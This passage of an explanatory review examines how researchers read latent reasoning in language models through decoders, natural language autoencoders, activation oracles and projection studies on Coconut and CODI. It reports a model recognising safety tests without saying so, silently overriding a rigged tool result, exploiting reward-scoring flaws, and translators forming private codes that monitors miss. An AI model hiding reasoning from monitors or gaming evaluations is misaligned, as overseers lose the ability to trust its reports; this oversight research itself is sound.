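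A correct printout doesn't prove that the latent step contained everything printed. The decoder has the same architecture as the reasoning model and writes one token at a time, so after writing "3 × 4 =" it can calculate the 12 itself, even if the latent step held only the 3, the 4 and the multiplication. The latent step may also hold information that the printout leaves out, because the loss rewards it for containing the written step but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. Concept scores can leak for the same reason.

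A larger decoder doesn't help. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama and CODI, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but decoders with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. Wei and colleagues suspect that a decoder copied from the same model shares its internal representations, while a larger one has to learn them. If so, developers can't just use their most capable model as the decoder and train against it.

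### Wrong translations of right answers

Discrete Latent Reasoning, which builds its codes from pictures of written solutions, also has a decoder, and Chang and colleagues published some of the decoder's mistakes. They trained the decoder alongside the reasoning model but blocked its training signal from reaching that model, so the decoder learned to read the codes without influencing them.

One question asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoded reasoning reaches the right number, 540, but gives it in miles instead of metres. In another, the decoded text changes a worker's name from Eliza to Ethan and calls her overtime "extra comic pays". Chang and colleagues call such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic is still correct. That is fair for word problems, but if a model were reasoning about whose account to delete, the name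 would be the most important word to translate correctly.

A more troubling example is a question about a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. Asked how many years it will take to start making money, the model correctly answers 1. The decoded reasoning multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get $135, multiplies that by 12, and stops. Nothing in it leads to 1. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the decoder. That may be right, but the codes may also have contributed little to the answer, which is easy to guess because the first year's sales far exceed the costs. We can't tell from this example which explanation is correct, but in either case the translation would mislead someone relying on it.

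### Checking the text against the state

Training an auxiliary decoder requires a written step as the target, and most hidden states have none. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They test whether a second model can rebuild the hidden state from a description of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the compressed form is English text.

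The first half, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the hidden state inserted where one word's embedding would go. It then writes a few short paragraphs. The second half, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer the state came from. It reads the description and produces a vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's state comes from reading a description rather than the original text, so a learned linear map has to convert it.

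Training minimises the squared distance between the original state $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring its output closer to the true state. The verbaliser can't learn this way because it outputs words, which training can't adjust by small amounts as it can numbers. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

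Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. They first used these descriptions to train both halves of the system, the one that turns hidden states into text and the one that reconstructs the hidden states from that text. This gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without the first stage, reconstruction sometimes improved while the text degenerated into gibberish. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require readable text, and the readability comes from the initial training and the penalty.

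### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's native language from spurious cues. The auditors then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

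In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used its own result. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing the descriptions could change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half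 the time.

Their most extensive test checked whether the model recognises safety tests without saying so. For each transcript, they described the states at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the rate at 26% for one coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations. The rate fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested.

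These checks make it likely that the descriptions reflect something real, but the rate is useful only for comparisons, because descriptions can miss things. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's own writing did. They didn't mention it even at tokens right beside a sentence in which Opus 4.6 said it suspected a test. So a fact's absence from a description is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

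### Asking a state questions

Activation oracles let a researcher ask directly about a hidden state, for instance "Is the model aware that it is being tested?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them on a broad mix of questions so that they would work on new ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists what the training usually includes: conversations with known properties, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after a given state.

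Asking an oracle a question is convenient, but the question also gives it something to guess from. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simply rewording the questions shifted scores by as much as 10%. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently produced an unrelated, made-up explanation that users choose the brand name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. An unprompted description that mentions testing is stronger evidence than a "yes" to a question about testing, because no question suggested the topic.

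*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes another problem, which also applies to other translators. A hidden state often contains enough information to recover much of the surrounding text. An oracle can reconstruct this text and answer from it, as any reader could, without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. An oracle that does this would do well on most tests but fail when the reasoning departs from the text, which is when an overseer would need it most.

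Oracles seem well suited to continuous thoughts because these thoughts have no accompanying text to read. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes one developer's attempt to use them this way, on a version of CODI based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The hardest part was finding training questions with known answers, since nobody knows what a given continuous thought means. The developer settled on three tasks: predicting how removing a thought would affect the answer, predicting the answer early, and guessing the original question.

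The oracle's readings were "mostly coherent but wrong". When the developer asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle would give a number such as 72, the final answer. All three training tasks involved the final answer, so the oracle had learned to extract that and little else. These are informal notes on one small model, and better tasks might give better results. The notes also propose training a model to write text that leads to the same hidden state as the continuous thought. This is close to an NLA, which needs no labels. The training would still need a sensible starting point, which written steps like those Wei and colleagues use could provide.

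### What a good reconstruction proves

Suppose a verbaliser describes a state in the pen problem as "a shopper pays for pens with a £20 note, and a number comes next". This description might be enough to pick out the state from a thousand others, but it doesn't show whether the state contains 12, 8 or neither.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reconstruction rewards descriptions for identifying a state, not for describing it accurately. It cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the state's numbers, were better at determining basic facts about the same states. FVE has a similar weakness because it averages over all the ways states vary, so a translator could omit a small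 but crucial signal and its score would barely drop.

False claims in the text can also help reconstruct the hidden state. Given a passage about Korean history, Anthropic's verbaliser generated a false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical chronicle. That claim still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones hurt reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims related to the topic hurt it more than deleting irrelevant ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training while reconstruction improved. The researchers advise trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

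*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. The rate at which reconstruction relied on claims differed from the rate at which the claims were true by 0.30 to 0.80. Rewarding the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction relied on raised the score by changing which sentences the metric counted, without solving the problem.

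Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the verbaliser's choice of words and their order probably carried little hidden information. But the test misses codes in the content, because a faithful paraphrase keeps every claim, including the false ones. If "mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" has come to mean "is about Korean records", it will still mean that in French.

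A true description may also come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the software that scores its answers. The model had learned about the flaws from documents about a fictional Oxford study. AI investigators with an NLA could trace the behaviour to this source without seeing the training data, though Dubach puts their success rate at 12% to 15%. Some descriptions even named the study. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too, and a faint hint in the state might have been enough for it to recall the rest. Such descriptions can still give an investigator leads, but they can't be relied on as a record of the state.

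*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) offers some evidence that a translator need not be a copy of the model it reads. A 4-billion-parameter model read the states of larger models better than translators built from those models did. A different model would not share the original's memories, although it would still bring its own general knowledge. The evidence supports the claim that the translated text contains many good clues to what the state encodes. This is a weaker claim than "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is how Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method.

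### Reasoning through the translator

The translator described so far reads the hidden states without affecting the reasoning. Designers could instead make the reasoning pass through it. After each latent step, the verbaliser would describe the state, the system would discard it, and the reconstructor would build the next input from the description alone. If the software also cleared the stored keys and values from earlier latent steps, information from those steps could reach later ones only through the text.

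The depth depends heavily on whether this text counts as readable. For example, the 60-layer model has a depth of 4,920 per pass and reasons through 1,000 latent steps. If the text counts, the longest unread chain runs through the reconstructor, the reasoning model and the verbaliser's first word, which is at most about three passes, or 14,760. If the text doesn't count, the 1,000 passes through the reasoning model alone add up to 4.9 million.

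Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research say that an autoencoder doesn't meet their conditions if developers have strongly optimised it. They class it with the ciphers that those conditions rule out, because the reasoning takes place in vectors and the words only have to carry them. Training scores each description by how well it restores a vector, so it favours a misleading phrase over an accurate one wherever the misleading phrase restores the vector better.

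The opposing view is that the origin of the text shouldn't matter if people can read everything that passes through and the system works from its meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paraphrase test could check whether the system works from the meaning, though Redwood's rule would not take the result into account. Developers could even leave a paraphraser running permanently between the verbaliser and the reconstructor.

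This view has some merit for today's autoencoders, whose text still works after it is paraphrased. However, paraphrasing doesn't remove false claims that the autoencoder has learned to use as a private code, and Anthropic's own results suggest that false claims already help it reconstruct hidden states. Software could check claims about the input and delete the wrong ones, but claims about the model's reasoning, such as "plans to rhyme with rabbit", usually have nothing to be checked against.

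The text is also most readable when the reconstruction is poor. An FVE of 0.7 leaves out 30% of the variation between states, and a reasoning model might not work with what remains. The rabbit experiment provides weak evidence of this. Adding the difference between two reconstructions often changed the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but replacing the state with the edited reconstruction, as a loop would do, had no effect. Replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder at a different layer. Developers who wanted the loop to reason well would push for better reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough such pressure would probably produce hidden codes.

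Redwood's position therefore seems right for a near-perfect autoencoder, though "strongly optimised" doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much. A pair trained only on ordinary summaries would be much less suspect, but it would also lose much more of the state.

A word bottleneck is safer when the system has to preserve human sentences. The sentence-by-sentence system of Hwang and colleagues also turns vectors into text and back, but the version that reproduces sentences starts from human text, compresses it into a vector and has to recover the text. Training therefore shapes the vector to fit the words. An NLA instead has to recover a vector from the text it produces, so training can change the words to fit the vector.

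Translating hidden states into text may take too many tokens to be practical, even if it is possible in principle. Anthropic's verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each state, so describing six continuous thoughts about a word problem would take about 3,000. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a model that wrote out its steps solved the same kind of problem in about 120 tokens.

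## What have researchers managed to read in models that already reason this way?

Translators, codebooks and word bottlenecks all add computation or reduce accuracy, so each is worth using only if it lets people read more than they could without it. Coconut and CODI are the baseline for that comparison because they feed hidden states back in place of words and have no built-in checkpoint. Researchers have still read quite a lot in them with simple tools.

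*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) covers both systems on two base models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 (one billion). Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate models for three datasets, with six latent steps per problem. GSM8k-Aug is an enlarged version of the GSM8k word problems that gives each solution as a list of equations. The other two, ProsQA and PrOntoQA, are similar sets of logic puzzles, but PrOntoQA has fewer false trails.

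### Do the models need their latent steps?

We learn little about a model's reasoning from a description of a latent step if the model would have given the same answer without that step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore cut the latent reasoning short by inserting the closing marker after zero to five steps. They made the model answer at once and compared that answer with the one it gave after all six. Suppose the answers after zero to six steps are 9, 12, 8, 12, 8, 8 and 8. The model first reaches its final answer, 8, after two steps but settles on it only after four, or 67% of its reasoning steps.

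The table gives the average share of its reasoning, in per cent, that each model needed before its answer settled.

| Base model and method | GSM8k-Aug | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written steps | 99.3 | 97.7 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, written steps | 90.6 | 74.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
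| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 37.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the latent reasoning models almost always gave the same final answer without any latent steps. In a second test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent step with the average step at that position, which removes anything specific to the problem. This again made little difference on the logic puzzles, where accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, but accuracy on the word problems fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

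Yet Coconut on GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA, while a model trained to answer directly scored 76.0%. The difference seems to come from training, because only Coconut was trained on worked solutions. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could each answer directly, after written steps or after latent steps. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues had introduced this control in a December 2025 LessWrong post, *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* On both sets of logic puzzles, the direct mode scored the same as Coconut's latent mode and within 0.4 points of CODI's.

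Hao and colleagues saw Coconut narrow to one candidate on ProsQA puzzles, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that this candidate was the model's final answer, which it could already give before any latent step. This undercuts the idea that Coconut searches many branches of a puzzle at once, although it may still search while reading the question. PrOntoQA doesn't require a search, since a model can solve every puzzle by moving at each fork to the category that the text mentions most often.

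Even on the word problems, latent steps helped the three-mode models surprisingly little. Scores with latent steps ranged from 2.4 points below to 5.9 points above those for answering directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured the 2.4-point loss with CODI on the one-billion-parameter Llama, but Cywinski and colleagues measured a 4.9-point gain with the same combination. Written steps beat latent steps in all four of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

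The models whose states the researchers went on to read had learned only one way of answering, and they depend on their latent steps for arithmetic. But a model can depend on steps it could have learned to do without. A company will presumably adopt latent reasoning in a frontier model because the gain is large, and none of the models in these experiments gained that much from it.

### Searching for a known solution

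The latent steps were unused on the logic puzzles, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them only on the word problems. They used vocabulary projection to list the ten tokens that each hidden state most resembles. They then used a backtracking search to check whether a complete solution was spread across these lists. The search started from the answer and looked in earlier states for the numbers used in the last equation. It then looked further back for the numbers used to calculate each of those, and so on.

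In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. She spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords and 5 × 8 = 40 minutes on sudokus, for a total of 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. The table shows the numbers among the top three tokens at each of Coconut's hidden states. There are seven states because the opening marker produces one before the six latent steps.

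| State | Numbers in the top three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30, −20, 20 |
| 3 | none |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40, 7.0, 44 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 70, 74 |

The answer, 70, is the sum of 30 and 40. The search finds 40 in the fifth state and its factors, 5 and 8, in the fourth. It finds 30 in the second state and its factors, 3 and 10, in the first. Every number appears before the result that depends on it, so the search counts the solution as found. The search ignores the signs × and + because the projections rarely show them.

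When Coconut on GPT-2 answered a problem correctly, the search found the dataset's own solution 54% of the time. Allowing other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under the most generous rules, but only 8% to 17% when every number had to appear in a latent state. Their latent states mostly hold intermediate results rather than the numbers given in the question.

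These percentages are weaker evidence than they may seem. Ana's pen problem supplies the 4, the 3 and the 20, so under the generous rules the search only has to find 12 in some state before the answer. As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five random solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so lists of ten tokens are too short to contain just anything. But the question supplies few of the numbers in an unrelated solution. A stricter control would be to search for wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers, such as 20 − (3 + 4).

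When the models answered incorrectly, the search found a correct solution only 24% to 36% of the time. This is lower than the rate for correct answers partly because the search first requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model is right, but it was true for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers, so about half of them failed before the search reached any latent state. Among the rest, the success rate must be between 43% and 77%. The latent steps of many wrongly answered problems therefore contain all the numbers of a correct solution.

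In some of these cases, the reading shows what went wrong. In one problem, Bailey receives a $5 allowance each week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the task is to find how much she had at the start. The correct answer is $60, but Coconut answered $140. The projections show the correct total allowance, 40, followed by 140, with 60 much further down the list at the answer position. The model seems to have added the allowance to the $100 instead of subtracting it.

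The search succeeds much less often on longer problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a solution in 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long solutions, though a longer solution also gives the search more places to fail. They cite Liang and Pan, who found that CODI's states encoded the intermediate values in chains of calculations with fewer than three steps, but not the middle values in longer chains.

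Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard their rates as lower bounds, because the search can miss solutions that are present. In a problem about crabs, Coconut adds three numbers at once, while the dataset's solution adds them in two stages, so the search looks for a subtotal that the model doesn't use. In another problem, the model stores 30% as "30", while the dataset has 30/100. A third case is less reassuring, because the intermediate result, 21, is missing from the lists, although 210 and 2100 appear. The projection may have garbled the 21, or the model may have reached the right answer by a route that the projection doesn't show.

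### Reading a solution that nobody supplied

An overseer usually has no worked solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, starts from the latent states and works back to possible equations behind each one. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in a state as the result of a step, lists every combination of available numbers and the four arithmetic operations that would give this result, and tests these candidate equations by changing the question.

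In their example, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Ten times as many medals have been given out as the two of them have together. CODI's third state shows 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or, by coincidence, from 5 + 22 − 10. The two candidates make different predictions when the question changes:

| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 gives | 22 − 5 gives | The state shows |
|---|---|---|---|
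| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three. The same method finds 22 + 17 = 39 in later states, then 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. It works backwards from the answer to link these steps into a full solution.

For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining found a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The lowest figure is probably the most informative, since the coincidental equation in the medals problem passed one test. But requiring all three can be too strict, because changing the question sometimes leads the model to a new mistake.

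The model makes two such mistakes on the medals problem. When Izzy has 6 fewer medals, the states show 16 and then 40, although 22 + 16 is 38, and the model answers 400. Anyone reading the states could see where the error began. When Ali has 21 medals instead, the states correctly show 16 and 37, but the model answers 367 rather than 370. That error came in the final multiplication, after the latent steps.

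Forward chaining verified a solution much less often when the model's answer was wrong, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the absence of a readable solution could be a warning that the answer is wrong. Such a warning would be useful, but it would not show what the model had done.

Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama changed CODI's rates by no more than 8 points but lowered Coconut's by up to 49. Coconut may be doing less of its reasoning in its latent steps on Llama, rather than reasoning more opaquely as the model grows. It settles on its answer after less than a quarter of those steps, and it lost only 5.8 points when averages replaced them.

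The method requires that every number be a single token and appear only once, that the possible operations be few and known, and that each step trace back to a number in the question. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified. The method would fail on a puzzle whose every step is "true" or "false", because many different steps would share the same result.

### Swapping one state for another

Changing the question shows that a hidden state follows an intermediate value, but not that later steps use that value. Cywinski and colleagues tested whether they do by activation patching, which means replacing one hidden state with another to see how the answer changes. They used CODI on the one-billion-parameter Llama and wrote 20 templates for three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8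 + 16 = 24.

Vocabulary projection showed the first intermediate value, 8, in the third latent vector and the second, 16, in the fifth. The final answer didn't appear in the latent vectors, because the written solutions used in training leave out the last step. Across 1,000 problems, the intermediate values usually had high probability even when the model answered incorrectly.

Cywinski and colleagues then replaced the third or fifth vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy fell noticeably when those problems had a different intermediate value, but didn't change when they had the same one. Replacing the other vectors with either kind of average didn't affect accuracy, and even random vectors in the last two positions didn't lower it.

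They also checked whether a swap produced the specific answer it should. If the fifth vector in the team problem stood for 20 instead of 16, the answer should become 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than with a random vector, though still not very often. Only one vector had changed, and the question still pointed to the original answer.

They also blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's internal states over 50 versions of each template, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% when nothing was altered. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, but vectors with different values didn't help. This is good evidence that the readable number is most of what these vectors contribute to the answer.

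The model also does much of its computation outside the latent vectors. In the team problem, the answer can be calculated from 8 and 16 without looking at the question again, yet across the templates the model reached only about a third of its normal accuracy when it had only the latent vectors. Cywinski and colleagues found that the model had already worked out some intermediate results and answers while reading the question.

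The projection also reads something slightly different from what the answer step receives. CODI writes its answer by attending to stored keys and values from the latent positions. *Latent reasoning sprint 4*, an informal follow-up on the same model, looked for the directions along which the states vary most. It found a clear separation between odd and even latent steps in the hidden states, but no readable directions in the stored keys and values. This method would miss a signal that causes little variation, so the keys and values may still be readable.

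### Mapping latent vectors onto written steps

Evidence from larger models comes from Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, who trained Coconut and CODI on models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 problems from GSM8k and recorded both the latent vectors and the hidden states of an equivalent model that wrote out its steps. They then trained a linear map $f$ to turn one into the other:

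$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(f(\bar z_t),\, c_t\big)\big]$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the average of the latent vectors assigned to step $t$, and $c_t$ is the hidden state at the end of the written version of that step. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The map raised the cosine by 0.61 over the unchanged latent vectors. In a separate test with vocabulary projection, the top token was correct 38% of the time.

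Chang, Bai and colleagues describe this as reconstructing the written steps with high fidelity. But the map produces a vector, which someone would still have to turn into text. The comparison is also lenient, because latent vectors and written-step states may occupy different regions of the space. A map could then gain a lot just by learning where written-step states usually lie, without learning anything about the particular problem. Comparing the map with a fixed average state, or with a map trained on mismatched problems, would show how much of the 0.61 is specific to each solution.

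Their own interventions suggest that these models make little use of their latent vectors. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing a problem's latent vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, whereas doing the same with written reasoning changed 95.0%. The map might therefore succeed because the latent vectors and the written steps come from the same question, even if the vectors contribute little to the answer.

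Chang, Bai and colleagues point to other results that support their reading. Small edits to an early vector, designed to push the model towards a chosen answer, changed up to 24.1% of answers. But this is a larger effect than removing every vector had, so it shows how far a deliberate push can move the model and is weak evidence of what the vector normally does. Nudging latent vectors in the direction given by the map provides better evidence, since it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points in all 18 combinations of model, method and maths test. These gains are small but consistent, so the map probably captures something useful.

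### How far the results carry

The best evidence of readable reasoning comes from models with at most a billion parameters doing school arithmetic. Arithmetic suits vocabulary projection unusually well because an intermediate result is often a single token with an exact meaning, whereas a thought such as "this looks like a test" has no token of its own. Even in arithmetic, the projection can leave out much. For three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four models, the ten listed tokens covered at least 90% of the probability in a typical problem, but CODI on Llama needed about 5,000 tokens to cover as much.

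Training may explain much of the readability. Both systems learn from written solutions, and CODI learns to write them with the same weights that produce its latent vectors. Cywinski and colleagues argue that CODI is still a reasonable test because its training puts relatively little pressure on the latent vectors to resemble language. That is true of the vectors themselves, but a network that has learned to write "3 + 5 = 8" has an obvious way to represent the same step in its latent vectors. Cywinski and colleagues warn, as do Dilgren and Wiegreffe, that models that learn latent reasoning without written examples may be much harder to read.

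Findings on other models give some support to this warning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found that small models trained from scratch to reason in vectors search several branches of a ProsQA puzzle at once, while adapted language models do not. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who examined a looped model and found little sign of reasoning that resembles written steps. Its projections became less meaningful as the number of loops grew. When Wei and colleagues gave Coconut more latent steps, its states collapsed until they were nearly identical. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports the same collapse in CODI. We can therefore infer little about a model that takes a thousand steps from readings of one that takes six.

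Finding the right numbers also doesn't show that latent reasoning produced them. Aswal and colleagues ran the same kind of projection on their control model without fed-back states, and its projections matched the intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

A built-in checkpoint should at least beat these plain readings on the same model. This would be easy to test with SIM-CoT, which trains Coconut and CODI with a decoder that has to write out each step. Running the backtracking search on models trained with and without the decoder would show whether it makes the states themselves more readable or only translates them into fluent text. Five-step problems and problems the model gets wrong would be the most useful, because the plain readings do worst on them.

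## How much can a compressed state hold, and how much of it can be read?

Vocabulary projection turned each of Coconut's hidden states into a few likely words, but a hidden state can hold far more. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most $\log_2 131{,}072 = 17$ bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, as much as 3,855 tokens. This is an upper limit, and how much a model passes on in a vector depends on what its layers write there and what later layers can read from it.

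### Packing a long text into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from a single vector. They froze the model, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector by gradient descent until the model could predict the text from it. The vector entered the model where a word's embedding normally would, as Coconut's continuous thoughts do.

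In Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book. It could also hold 1,568 tokens of fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model wasn't just reproducing its training data. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

Prose needs fewer bits per token than random words because the model can guess much of it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. The amounts were similar for all three kinds of text, at 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. That is only about 7% of the vector's capacity, but carrying that much information would take at least 286 tokens.

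The original study counted a text as recovered if the model predicted 99% of its tokens while receiving the correct earlier tokens at each step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test is too lenient. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token, and an early mistake throws off everything after it. For 1,568-token texts on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.96% with the correct tokens supplied but only 40% when the model generated the text on its own. Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the text one token at a time, adding each token only after the model had reproduced everything so far. They still reached an average of 1,438 tokens with no errors, so the original finding holds up well.

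A continuous thought today probably carries far less than 4,866 bits, because a model doesn't tune each vector for up to 5,000 steps while it reasons. According to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders that compress text directly fit only about ten tokens into each vector without loss. But latent reasoning models also learn by gradient descent to make their vectors useful to later passes, so longer training might close some of the gap.

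The packed vectors would be hard to interpret. When Kuratov and colleagues packed the same text several times from different starting points, the vectors often differed about as much as vectors for different texts do, so a reader couldn't identify a vector's content by finding a similar vector whose content is known. Points on the line between two working vectors also gave errors.

The model can do little with a packed text except recite it. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a packed vector together with the original text and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would score 25%. On a test where the model had to write its answer, packing the prompt brought accuracy close to zero. Experiments that measure how much text a vector can make a model repeat may therefore greatly overstate how much the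 model can usefully reason with.

### Folding a history into a state of fixed size

Recurrent models such as Mamba and the DeltaNets are only moderately deeper than transformers, but they have to compress the text as they process it. Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that ordinary attention doesn't compress the text at all, so its cache of keys and values grows with every token. A recurrent layer has a state of fixed size that must hold whatever later tokens will need. In Mamba, gates computed from the current token set how much of that token the layer writes to the state and how much of the old state fades.

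DeltaNets use the state as a lookup table, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. In the simplest version, the layer adds each new item to a matrix $S$ and reads it by multiplication:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $k_t$ is the key under which the layer stores the value $v_t$, and $q_t$ is the query. Suppose each key in the pen problem has two numbers and each value is a single number. The layer stores the price, 3, under the key (1, 0) and the number of pens, 4, under (0, 1). The state is then (3, 4), and the query (1, 0) returns 3. The layer then has to store the payment, 20. No third key can be perpendicular to both of the first two, so the layer uses (0.6, 0.8). The state becomes (15, 20), and the query for the price returns 15 instead of 3.

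A DeltaNet first looks up what the state already returns for the new key, and writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

where $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to overwrite. Before the payment arrives, the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 5. With $\beta_t = 1$, the layer adds the missing 15 times the key, and the state becomes (12, 16). The query for the payment now returns exactly 20, but the query for the price returns 12. With these unlucky numbers the old content is gone completely, because an empty layer that stored only the payment would also end up at (12, 16). Usually part of it would survive. Items must start to interfere once there are more of them than the keys have dimensions.

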